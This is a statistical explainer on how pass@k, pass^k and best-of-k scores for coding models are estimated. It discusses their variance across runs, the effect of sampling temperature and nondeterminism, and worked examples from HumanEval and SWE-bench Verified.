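# Pass@k and best-of-k scores for code models: variance between runs, sampling temperature and retry limits

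## What do pass@k and best-of-k measure?

Pass@k (read "pass at k") is a score for AI models that write code. An evaluator gives the model k attempts at each task in a benchmark, runs automated tests on every attempt, and counts the task as solved if at least one attempt passes. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@100 is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in 100 attempts. Best-of-k is a looser name for several scores that keep the best of k attempts but differ in who or what picks it.

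In this report, an attempt is one complete try at a task, from the original prompt to a tested result. A run is one pass over the whole benchmark, usually with one attempt per task. Other sources use different terms for an attempt. The AI company Anthropic calls it a trial, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) call it a sample in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

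### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are small pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. An unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the program, so the same prompt may produce a working function on one attempt and a broken one on the next.

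Temperature controls how varied these draws are. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which in principle removes the randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests in batches.

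The sampling seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should reproduce the same draws. It is separate from the training seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, so a new training seed gives a new model. Papers also use "seed" loosely to mean a repeated run. For example, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports one agent's score "across five seeds".

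### Tests and benchmarks

Researchers used to grade generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. This is unreliable because a correct program can look very different from the reference, while a nearly identical one can contain a fatal bug. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that wrong programs often got higher scores than right ones on BLEU, a common measure of textual overlap. They argued for using unit tests instead, which automatically run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. A wrong program can still pass if the tests cover too few cases.

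Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. There are 7.7 tests per problem on average. The team wrote the problems by hand because the model's training data, taken from GitHub, already contained solutions to many published problems.

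SWE-bench Verified tests something closer to a programmer's job. Each of its 500 tasks is a real issue, typically a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An agent, meaning a model plus a scaffold (the software that gives it tools), receives the text of the issue and the project's whole codebase, and must edit the files to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests, hidden from the agent, that the edited code must pass. The first set fails before the fix and checks that the issue is resolved. The second set passes before the fix and checks that the edit broke nothing else. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks after 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

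An attempt involves much more on SWE-bench Verified than on HumanEval, where it is one short stretch of text. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified containing 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per attempt, and each call is another chance for two attempts to diverge. Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Hardware can affect scores too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another agent benchmark, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

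SWE-bench Verified is no longer the standard benchmark for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score. Its reviewers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Leading models could also recite some of the solutions from memory. Vendors now report results on newer benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0 in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). But SWE-bench Verified is still a rich source of data on repeated attempts.

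### From a search budget to pass@k

Allowing many attempts per task predates today's code models. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode (a program described line by line in plain English) into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidate lines of code for each line of pseudocode. A search procedure then assembled the candidates into whole programs, starting with the model's most probable combination. Each trial compiled one program and ran it on a few public tests. The search stopped when a program passed or the system reached its limit on trials. The system submitted one program, which was then checked on further hidden tests.

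Their main metric was "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. Taking the top-rated translation of every line succeeded about 25% of the time, and a budget of 100 trials raised that to 44.7%. A follow-up on the same data, *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), also counted the problems solved within B trials.

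Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to Kulal's group, but Chen's version counts something different. Kulal's system tried programs in ranked order without repeating any. Chen's attempts are independent random draws from one model, so two can be the same. Kulal's system also had to commit to a program before the hidden tests ran, whereas pass@k uses the same tests to grade the attempts and to select the winner.

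Chen's group tested Codex, a GPT language model with 12 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem (a table in the same paper gives 72.3%). Both scores are now outdated, but the gap between them came from sampling alone, without any retraining.

### The success probability behind the score

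Take one task, one model and one fixed set-up, and let p be the probability that a single attempt passes the task's tests. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one passes is what remains:

pass@k for one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a benchmark of N tasks is the average of this quantity, where p_i is the success probability on task i:

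pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems with very different values of p for Codex. Adding 1 to every number in a list has p = 0.9. Summing the odd numbers in even positions has p = 0.17. Decoding a string whose letters have been shuffled in groups of three has p = 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts. With ten attempts, the formula gives a chance of at least one pass of almost 100% for the first problem, 84% for the second and 5% for the third. With a hundred attempts, the second problem is also almost certain to be solved, and the third has a 39% chance.

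Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it, or pass@k itself, from a finite number of attempts, and the choice of estimator matters. Milletarì and Kundu point out that p measures a task's difficulty only relative to a particular agent and grader. Another agent may solve the same task easily, and a task whose tests reject correct solutions, like many of those in OpenAI's audit, has a low p however good the model is.

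The derivation assumes that attempts are independent, which is easy to arrange for HumanEval but harder for agents, because an agent can change files, databases or accounts as it works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the standard formulas assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones, so the evaluator has to reset the environment between attempts. The formula does not apply to an agent that reads the error messages from its last failure before trying again.

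### The opposite score, pass^k

One success in k attempts is enough if a reliable test can find it, but a customer service agent that rebooks a flight wrongly has already caused the customer a problem. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task with independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it equals p^k, and the benchmark score is again the average over tasks. Pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises or stays level while pass^k falls or stays level. In the retail part of τ-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

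Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. "Bound" is a bit strong, since both change with the evaluator's choice of k, but reporting them together is useful. Snorkel AI (2026) lists pass^3, pass@1 and pass@3 side by side on its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard.

### Three things called best-of-k

People most often use "best-of-k" to mean that at least one of the k attempts passes, which is the same as pass@k. Chen and colleagues describe this as selection by an oracle who knows the unit tests in advance and can always pick a passing attempt if there is one. The score is realistic if the user has an equally good test, and otherwise it is an upper bound.

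Best-of-k also covers systems in which a selector submits one of the k attempts. A selector is a rule or model that chooses without seeing the hidden tests, so it can pick a wrong program even when another attempt is correct. Chen's group measured this effect on Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and an oracle that picks a correct program whenever there is one. When the selector instead picked the sample in which the model had the most confidence (the highest average log-probability per token), Codex-S solved 44.5%, so this selector achieved about a sixth of the oracle's gain over one sample.

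A selector works better when it has better information. On APPS, a set of programming problems that come with three worked examples each, Chen's group drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex and kept those that passed all three examples. On the introductory problems, a program drawn from those that passed was correct 22.8% of the time, against 4.1% without the filter. The oracle scored 25.0% with all 1,000 programs, so filtering on three public examples achieved most of the possible gain. Leaderboard readers can easily miss that a system used a selector. SWE-bench lists "multi-rollout and review type systems" alongside simple agent loops, and a system that makes several attempts but submits only one will look like a system that tried once.

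Best-of-k can also mean that the evaluator runs the entire benchmark k times and reports the highest total. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B ten times on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold. The average score was 23.9% and the best was 26.4%. Publishing only the best score would mean reporting a lucky run, since a user of the same agent should still expect about 24%.

A fourth use arises when graders give partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) scores agents on 100 software tasks with weighted criteria, so an attempt can earn anything from 0 to 1. With such a grader, best-of-k could mean the highest partial score among k attempts, and a task could then score 0.8 even if no attempt finished it.

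### A two-group benchmark

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each task in half of a 500-task benchmark and a 0.1 chance of solving each task in the other half. Its pass@1 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 50%. With two independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 on an easy task and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 on a hard one, so pass@2 is the average of those, 59%.

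| Score with two attempts per task | Who or what chooses | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@2 | the benchmark's own tests, task by task | 59% |
| One attempt submitted per task | a selector that picks at random | 50% |
| Better of two whole runs | the evaluator, after seeing both totals | about 51% |
| pass^2 | nobody, since both attempts must pass | 41% |

Pass@2 has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Putting the average success rate of 0.5 straight into the formula gives 1 − 0.5² = 75%, which is correct for a benchmark where every task has p = 0.5, but not for this one. The two benchmarks have the same pass@1 but differ by 16 points at pass@2, so an evaluator cannot predict from pass@1 alone how much a second attempt will add.

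The 50% score is an expected value. An evaluator who ran the model once on these 500 tasks might see 243 solved, or 258, and so has to ask how much such scores vary between runs and how that variation changes with k and temperature. The nine-point gap between pass@1 and pass@2 raises a different question. Both attempts used the same model, so it is not obvious whether the extra solved tasks show an ability that the first attempt missed or only the effect of sampling twice.

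## How is pass@k estimated, and does its variance shrink as k grows?

The direct way to measure pass@10 is to give a model ten attempts at each task. Chen and colleagues warned that this score can have high variance, so it may change a lot if the experiment is repeated. Each task contributes only a yes or a no, so a task with one passing attempt counts the same as a task with ten. They instead collected 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and used them to calculate how often a set of k attempts would include a pass. They reported scores for k up to 100.

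### Counting the groups that contain a pass

Suppose an evaluator collects n attempts at one task, and c of them pass. Now pick k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A group with no pass must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The share of groups with at least one pass is therefore

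estimate of pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all tasks.

Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through a case with n = 10 attempts, c = 3 successes and k = 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary success rate. At k = n the only group contains all n samples, so the estimate is 1 if any passed and 0 if none did. *SALT* (2026), a paper on training language models, evaluates with n = 8, so a task with three passes scores 3/8 on pass@1 and 1 on pass@8. *SALT* averages the results of five evaluation runs to make them more stable.

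The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Any group of k attempts picked without looking at the results is k independent attempts, so it contains a pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate is an average over all such groups. The groups overlap and so are not independent of one another, but an average of quantities with the same expected value has that expected value whether or not they are independent.

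The formula is awkward to compute directly because the numbers get very large (C(200, 100) has 59 digits). Chen's group published a short script that multiplies small fractions instead. In Lee's example it computes (1 − 5/10) × (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/8) = 0.083, which is the chance that a random group of five misses the first pass, then the second, then the third. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of hardware-design code, uses the same calculation. If there are fewer than k failures, every group must contain a pass, and the script returns 1.

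*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases in a single submission as n in the formula. The tests of one program are not independent attempts at the task, so the result would reflect how many tests that program passes rather than the value of trying again.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A simpler estimate that looks just as reasonable replaces p in the formula for pass@k with the observed success rate c/n, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. In Lee's example this is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832, well below 0.917.

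If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, so the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the higher estimate is too high. But the plug-in estimate is right only because three passes out of ten happened to match p. The evaluator could also have seen one pass or five. The table shows both estimates for every possible count when p = 0.3, n = 10 and k = 5.

| Passes out of 10 | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
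|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1.000 | 0.990 or more |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The plug-in estimate is about 7 points too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Getting two fewer passes than expected lowers the estimate from 0.832 to 0.410, while getting two more raises it only to 0.969. Milletarì and Kundu use the same reasoning to argue that the plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high, because the pass^k curve bends the other way.

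Plugging in c/n is equivalent to picking k attempts from the n while putting each one back before the next pick. This causes an error because the same failure can turn up twice in one group, and a repeated failure is not another chance to succeed.

A larger n reduces the bias, but how large n has to be depends on k. With Chen's n = 200 and k = 100, a task with p = 0.02 has a true pass@100 of 86.7%, but the plug-in estimate averages 79.6%, about 7 points too low.

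The main problem with the plug-in formula is that it is biased, meaning its average differs from the true pass@k. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects the formula because of its "excessive variance", but in the table above the plug-in estimate has a standard deviation (the typical distance from its own average) of 0.216, close to the unbiased estimate's 0.209.

### Why the evaluator needs at least k attempts

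The counting formula does not work when k is greater than n, since nobody can pick 20 attempts out of 10. Walder and Karkhanis use a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1950 to show that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists in this case.

For example, suppose the evaluator has one attempt and wants to estimate pass@2, which equals 2p − p². Any estimate must assign a number a to a failure and b to a pass, so its average is a(1 − p) + bp, a straight line in p. No choice of a and b makes this equal 2p − p² for every p, so the estimate must be wrong on average for some values of p. In general, the average of any estimate from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the same problem arises whenever n is less than k.

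An evaluator who wants pass@1000 from 50 attempts per task must therefore add an assumption, usually about how success probabilities are spread across tasks. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues do this for coding tasks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. The accuracy of such forecasts is a separate question from how to estimate pass@k when k is no larger than the number of attempts collected.

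### Variance with k fresh attempts per task

Whether pass@k becomes steadier as k grows depends on how the evaluator collects the attempts. In the direct method, every task gets k new attempts.

If each of k independent attempts solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is q = 1 − (1 − p)^k. The task's result is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q). This is largest at q = 1/2 and small when q is near 0 or 1, because the outcome is then almost certain. Adding attempts raises q, so the variance of a hard task first rises and then falls. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same variance, written as (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k).

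For a task with a success probability of p = 0.05 per attempt, the variance rises from 0.048 at k = 1 to 0.175 at k = 5 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at k = 14. It then falls to 0.006 at k = 100. The peak comes later for harder tasks. Chen et al. published success probabilities for three HumanEval problems. The variance peaks at 4 attempts for the problem with p = 0.17 and at about 138 for the one with p = 0.005. It falls from the start for the problem with p = 0.9, as it does for any task with p of at least 0.5.

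A benchmark mixes all of these. If tasks are independent, the variance of the number of solved tasks is the sum of q(1 − q) over the tasks. The standard deviation of the score is the square root of that sum divided by the number of tasks. The table shows this standard deviation for the two-group benchmark, which has 250 tasks with p = 0.9 and 250 with p = 0.1.

| Fresh attempts per task (k) | Expected pass@k | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
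|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 59.0% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 70.5% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 82.6% | 1.51 |
| 20 | 93.9% | 1.03 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.23 |

The standard deviation dips at k = 2, because the easy tasks are already almost certain to be solved and results on the hard ones don't yet vary much. As k grows, results on the hard tasks vary more, and the standard deviation peaks at 1.58 points at k = 7. Pass@10 is still noisier than pass@1, despite using ten times as many attempts. The variance falls permanently only once the hard tasks are also almost certain to be solved, when the overall score is close to 100%.

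That late fall in variance is not much use for comparing models. Suppose a second model is equally good on the easy tasks but has p = 0.15 on the hard ones. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 2.5 points higher, and the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With ten attempts, the expected gap grows to 7.6 points and the standard deviation stays at about 2.0, so pass@10 separates these two models better. With 50 attempts, the standard deviation drops to 0.23 points, but the gap drops to 0.24 because both models solve nearly everything. Averaging the success rates over the same 50 attempts would instead give a gap of 2.5 points with a standard deviation of only 0.28.

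### Variance when the same n attempts serve every k

Most papers now follow Chen et al., collecting n attempts once and computing pass@1, pass@10 and so on from the same results. Increasing k adds no new data, so there is no reason to expect the variance to shrink.

When n is much larger than k, the variance of the estimate for one task is approximately

k² × p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n

There are two ways to derive this formula. Kazdan's group uses the delta method, which starts from the observed success rate c/n, whose variance is p(1 − p)/n. The slope of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), determines how much small errors in c/n grow or shrink, so multiplying the variance by the slope squared gives the result. Walder and Karkhanis take a more intuitive route, using a theorem about averages over groups that depends on how much one attempt can change its group's outcome. A group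 succeeds if any of its k attempts passes, so one attempt makes a difference only when the other k − 1 all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k − 1).

For a given k, the variance is largest when p = 1/(2k). Tasks with p near 0.05 therefore add the most noise to pass@10, and tasks with p near 0.005 add the most to pass@100. Easier tasks almost always have a pass in any group, and much harder ones almost never do.

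For a given success rate per attempt, p, the variance of the estimate peaks when k is about 1/p. With 1,000 attempts at a task where p = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points for pass@1, 2.8 for pass@5, 5.2 for pass@20 and 0.5 for pass@100. This rise and fall resembles the pattern with fresh attempts, though all four estimates come from the same 1,000 results.

*MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models while they train, gives a more optimistic account. It compares the approximate variance of the pass@k estimate with p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt, and concludes that pass@k is drastically less noisy. But the improvement comes from averaging over n attempts, which would also reduce the variance of pass@1. It also depends on having enough attempts. At p = 0.05, the pass@10 estimate needs roughly 40 to have as low a variance as a single-attempt estimate of pass@1.

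Kazdan and colleagues also warn that a smooth curve of pass@k against k doesn't show that the estimates are precise. All the points for one task come from a single count, c, so if c is high by chance, every point on that task's curve is too high.

They also calculate that, if the evaluator knew each task's p, the best plan would be to give each task a number of attempts proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1). For pass@10 on the two-group benchmark, almost all extra attempts would go to the hard tasks. But nobody knows p in advance, and the unbiased formula still needs at least k attempts at every task.

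### Why the estimate is least stable when k is close to n

The formula above fails when k is a large fraction of n. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact one, which also explains what goes wrong. Pick two groups of k attempts at random from the same n, and suppose they share r attempts. Together they contain 2k − r different attempts, so the chance that both groups fail completely is (1 − p)^(2k − r). If they shared nothing, it would be (1 − p)^(2k). The exact variance of the estimate is the difference between these two numbers, averaged over all the overlaps that can occur:

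variance = Σ P(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

where P(r) is the probability that two random groups share r attempts.

When n is much larger than k, two groups of k attempts rarely share attempts, so averaging over many groups cancels most of the noise. As k approaches n, the groups become nearly identical, and averaging cancels little of it. At k = n, the only possible group is the full set of n attempts, and the formula becomes (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k), which is the variance from collecting exactly k attempts and the highest variance for a given k.

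Applied to the two-group benchmark, the exact formula gives these standard deviations, in points:

| Attempts collected per task (n) | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With 20 attempts per task, the noise keeps growing from pass@1 to pass@20. With 40 or 200 attempts, it peaks around pass@10 and then declines, but pass@20 is still at least twice as noisy as pass@1.

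For comparison with the pass@10 column, ten fresh attempts give a standard deviation of 1.51 points. Adding a second set of ten lowers it to 0.93 under Chen's formula, whereas scoring the two sets separately and averaging the scores would give 1.07. Chen's formula does better because it uses every possible group of ten, including those that mix attempts from both sets.

The two-group benchmark is modeled on the mix of 0.9 and 0.1 tasks in *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026), which also shows how few tasks can determine the last step of a pass@k curve. With four attempts per task, moving from pass@3 to pass@4 changes the estimate only for tasks with exactly one pass, which go from 0.75 to 1. Tasks with two or more passes already score 1 at k = 3, and tasks with none score 0 at both. Huang applied this to four recorded attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks by an agent built on OpenHands,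 an open-source scaffold. The agent's pass@3 was 68.5% and its pass@4 was 70.0%. Because each task with one pass gains 0.25, the whole 1.5-point rise came from about 6% of the tasks, or 30 of them. A few more or fewer single passes by chance would have changed the rise noticeably.

Even Chen's 200 attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about a single hard task. The HumanEval problem about decoding a shuffled string, with its true pass@100 of 39%, has the p at which the estimate for k = 100 is most uncertain. With 200 attempts, there is a 37% chance of no passes, which gives an estimate of 0, and another 37% chance of exactly one, which gives 50%. The standard deviation is 32 points. Averaging over a benchmark greatly reduces this uncertainty, but a benchmark of 164 tasks that were all this hard would still have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way.

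Researchers have turned this into rules of thumb for choosing n. QuestA sets n to at least 2k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in text in a flexible order, recommends between 2k and 4k. It supports this by calculating the margin of error if every task had the worst possible p. On MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems, that 95% margin is 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the model setting. The actual margin should be smaller, since real tasks won't all have the worst p.

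The rule is sensible, but it can't guarantee a precise score, because the margin also depends on the number of tasks. With 30 tasks instead of 974, the same calculation gives margins of about 8 and 11 points. According to the paper, many tasks in difficult sets have p = 0 and add no noise. That is true, but those tasks also add nothing to a comparison between models, so the result depends entirely on the few that remain.

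### Error bars for pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k has high variance, especially when k is close to the number of attempts, and ranks models less reliably than the average success rate does. They also object that its variance has no closed-form expression, so evaluators must bootstrap, resampling the recorded results thousands of times and recomputing the score each time. Milletarì and Kundu's exact formula answers this second objection, since an evaluator can now substitute c/n for p and get a standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the score) in one step.

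That shortcut understates the uncertainty when a task has no passes. Both c/n and the estimated standard error are then 0, as though the model could never solve the task. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the data don't justify that certainty. After ten failures in ten attempts, p could still be as high as 0.26 at the usual 95% confidence level, and the corresponding upper limit for pass@10 is 95%. On a hard benchmark, where many tasks have no passes, the reported error will tend to be too small.

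A Bayesian method avoids zero-width error bars. It starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for p, and updates it with the observed results. Hariri and colleagues use a uniform prior by default, which treats every value of p as equally likely. They apply the method to the average success rate, where it ranks the models in the same order as the plain average and gives an exact formula for the uncertainty. The choice of prior matters much more for pass@k. After ten failures, a uniform prior still gives an expected pass@10 of 48%, because values of p around 0.05 or 0.1 remain plausible. On a benchmark full of tasks that the model can't do, the resulting score would be far too high.

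One remedy is to learn the prior from the benchmark itself with a hierarchical model, in which the tasks share a common distribution of success probabilities and each task's estimate uses information from the others. If most tasks have either many passes or none, ten failures on a task are then much stronger evidence that its p is close to 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) suggests this approach for pass@k and says that it is unclear how best to build a conventional confidence interval. Verine and colleagues also pool information across coding tasks this way. However, the answer depends on the assumed shape of the common distribution, and the attempts provide little information about its lower end, where a task with p = 0.001 is hard to distinguish from an impossible one.

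Milletarì and Kundu follow convention and separate two sources of error. The first is random variation between attempts, which all the tables above describe. The second is the choice of tasks, which matters if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about programming tasks in general rather than these 500. For pass@10 on the two-group benchmark with 200 attempts per task, random variation between attempts contributes a standard deviation of 0.26 points. The choice of tasks contributes 0.78 points if the 500 tasks are treated as a random sample from a larger population, and the combined standard deviation is 0.82. Running more attempts can reduce the variation between attempts almost to zero, but the error from task choice shrinks only with more tasks.

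## How much do scores change between identical runs?

Bjarnason's group measured this variation for coding agents by repeating whole benchmark runs with nothing changed. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for agentic coding; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral.

The team tested each model with two scaffolds. It wrote one itself, a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, so no model could have seen it in training. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it to train their model. The team ran each model with each scaffold at the temperature the model's developers suggest (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and again at temperature 0. It ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on the 500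 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

| Model and scaffold | Mean score at suggested temperature | Standard deviation at suggested temperature (points) | Standard deviation at temperature 0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
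| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, the worst run scored 21.4% and the best 26.4%, a difference of 25 tasks. This gap tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is the better figure to compare. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues (2026), which found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

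### Is the spread larger than chance predicts?

If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a one-run score on 500 tasks can't exceed 2.2 points for any agent. The variance of one attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the task. This is at most 0.25, and the square root of 0.25/500 is 0.022. All 12 measured values are below this limit. The limit is loose, because an agent reaches it only if it has a 50% chance of solving each task.

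The study's figures for repeated attempts allow a tighter check.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning at least one pass and at least one failure in five attempts. This share is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. For a single task, the chance of a mixed result is

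1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5 = 5v(1 − v), where v = p(1 − p)

and v is the variance of one attempt. Since v is never more than 0.25, the factor 1 − v is always between 0.75 and 1. The average v must therefore be at least a fifth of the mixed share and at most four-fifteenths of it. For DeepSWE-preview, that puts the average between 0.075 and 0.100, which implies a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points between runs. The measured value was 1.5. For Devstral-2, the calculation gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the measured value was 1.1.

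A standard deviation calculated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so the spread in both agents' scores fits the prediction. Independent variation on individual tasks is enough to explain that spread, and there is no sign that anything made whole runs better or worse.

The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 in the study was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0. The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case (pass@k) and worst-case (pass^k) performance, but that can't be right, because the gap for DeepSWE-preview was 37.4 points. Devstral-2 solved fewer tasks in five attempts with R2E-Gym (about 60%) than in a single attempt with the nano-agent scaffold (nearly 64%).

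### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs, although in principle it should make all ten runs identical. The standard deviation at temperature 0 was larger than at the suggested temperature in four of the six pairs and equal in the other two. This happened both on the team's own GPUs and through Mistral's commercial service. Pooled across the six pairs, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points at temperature 0 and 1.2 at the suggested temperatures. These results don't show that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, because with ten runs per configuration chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

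The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token, so a different order slightly changes the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

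Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that the order of additions in language models varies because of batch size. A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can work through whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add up the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The company disputes the common assumption that the order varies because cores finish their work at unpredictable times. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same answer each time.

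The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The server would give identical answers to an identical set of requests, but one user's request is processed alongside different requests each time. Software that keeps the same order of additions for every batch size fixes this, but it runs somewhat slower.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared outputs at temperature 0 across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that they differed. Rounding errors could reverse the order of the two most likely tokens, causing the outputs to diverge from that point. Storing numbers with more precision, in 32 bits instead of the usual 16, made the results much more reproducible.

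Agents' scores also vary for reasons outside the model. For example, a command may take longer on one run than on another and hit a time limit. Making the model's arithmetic deterministic would not remove these differences.

### How one token can lead to a different result

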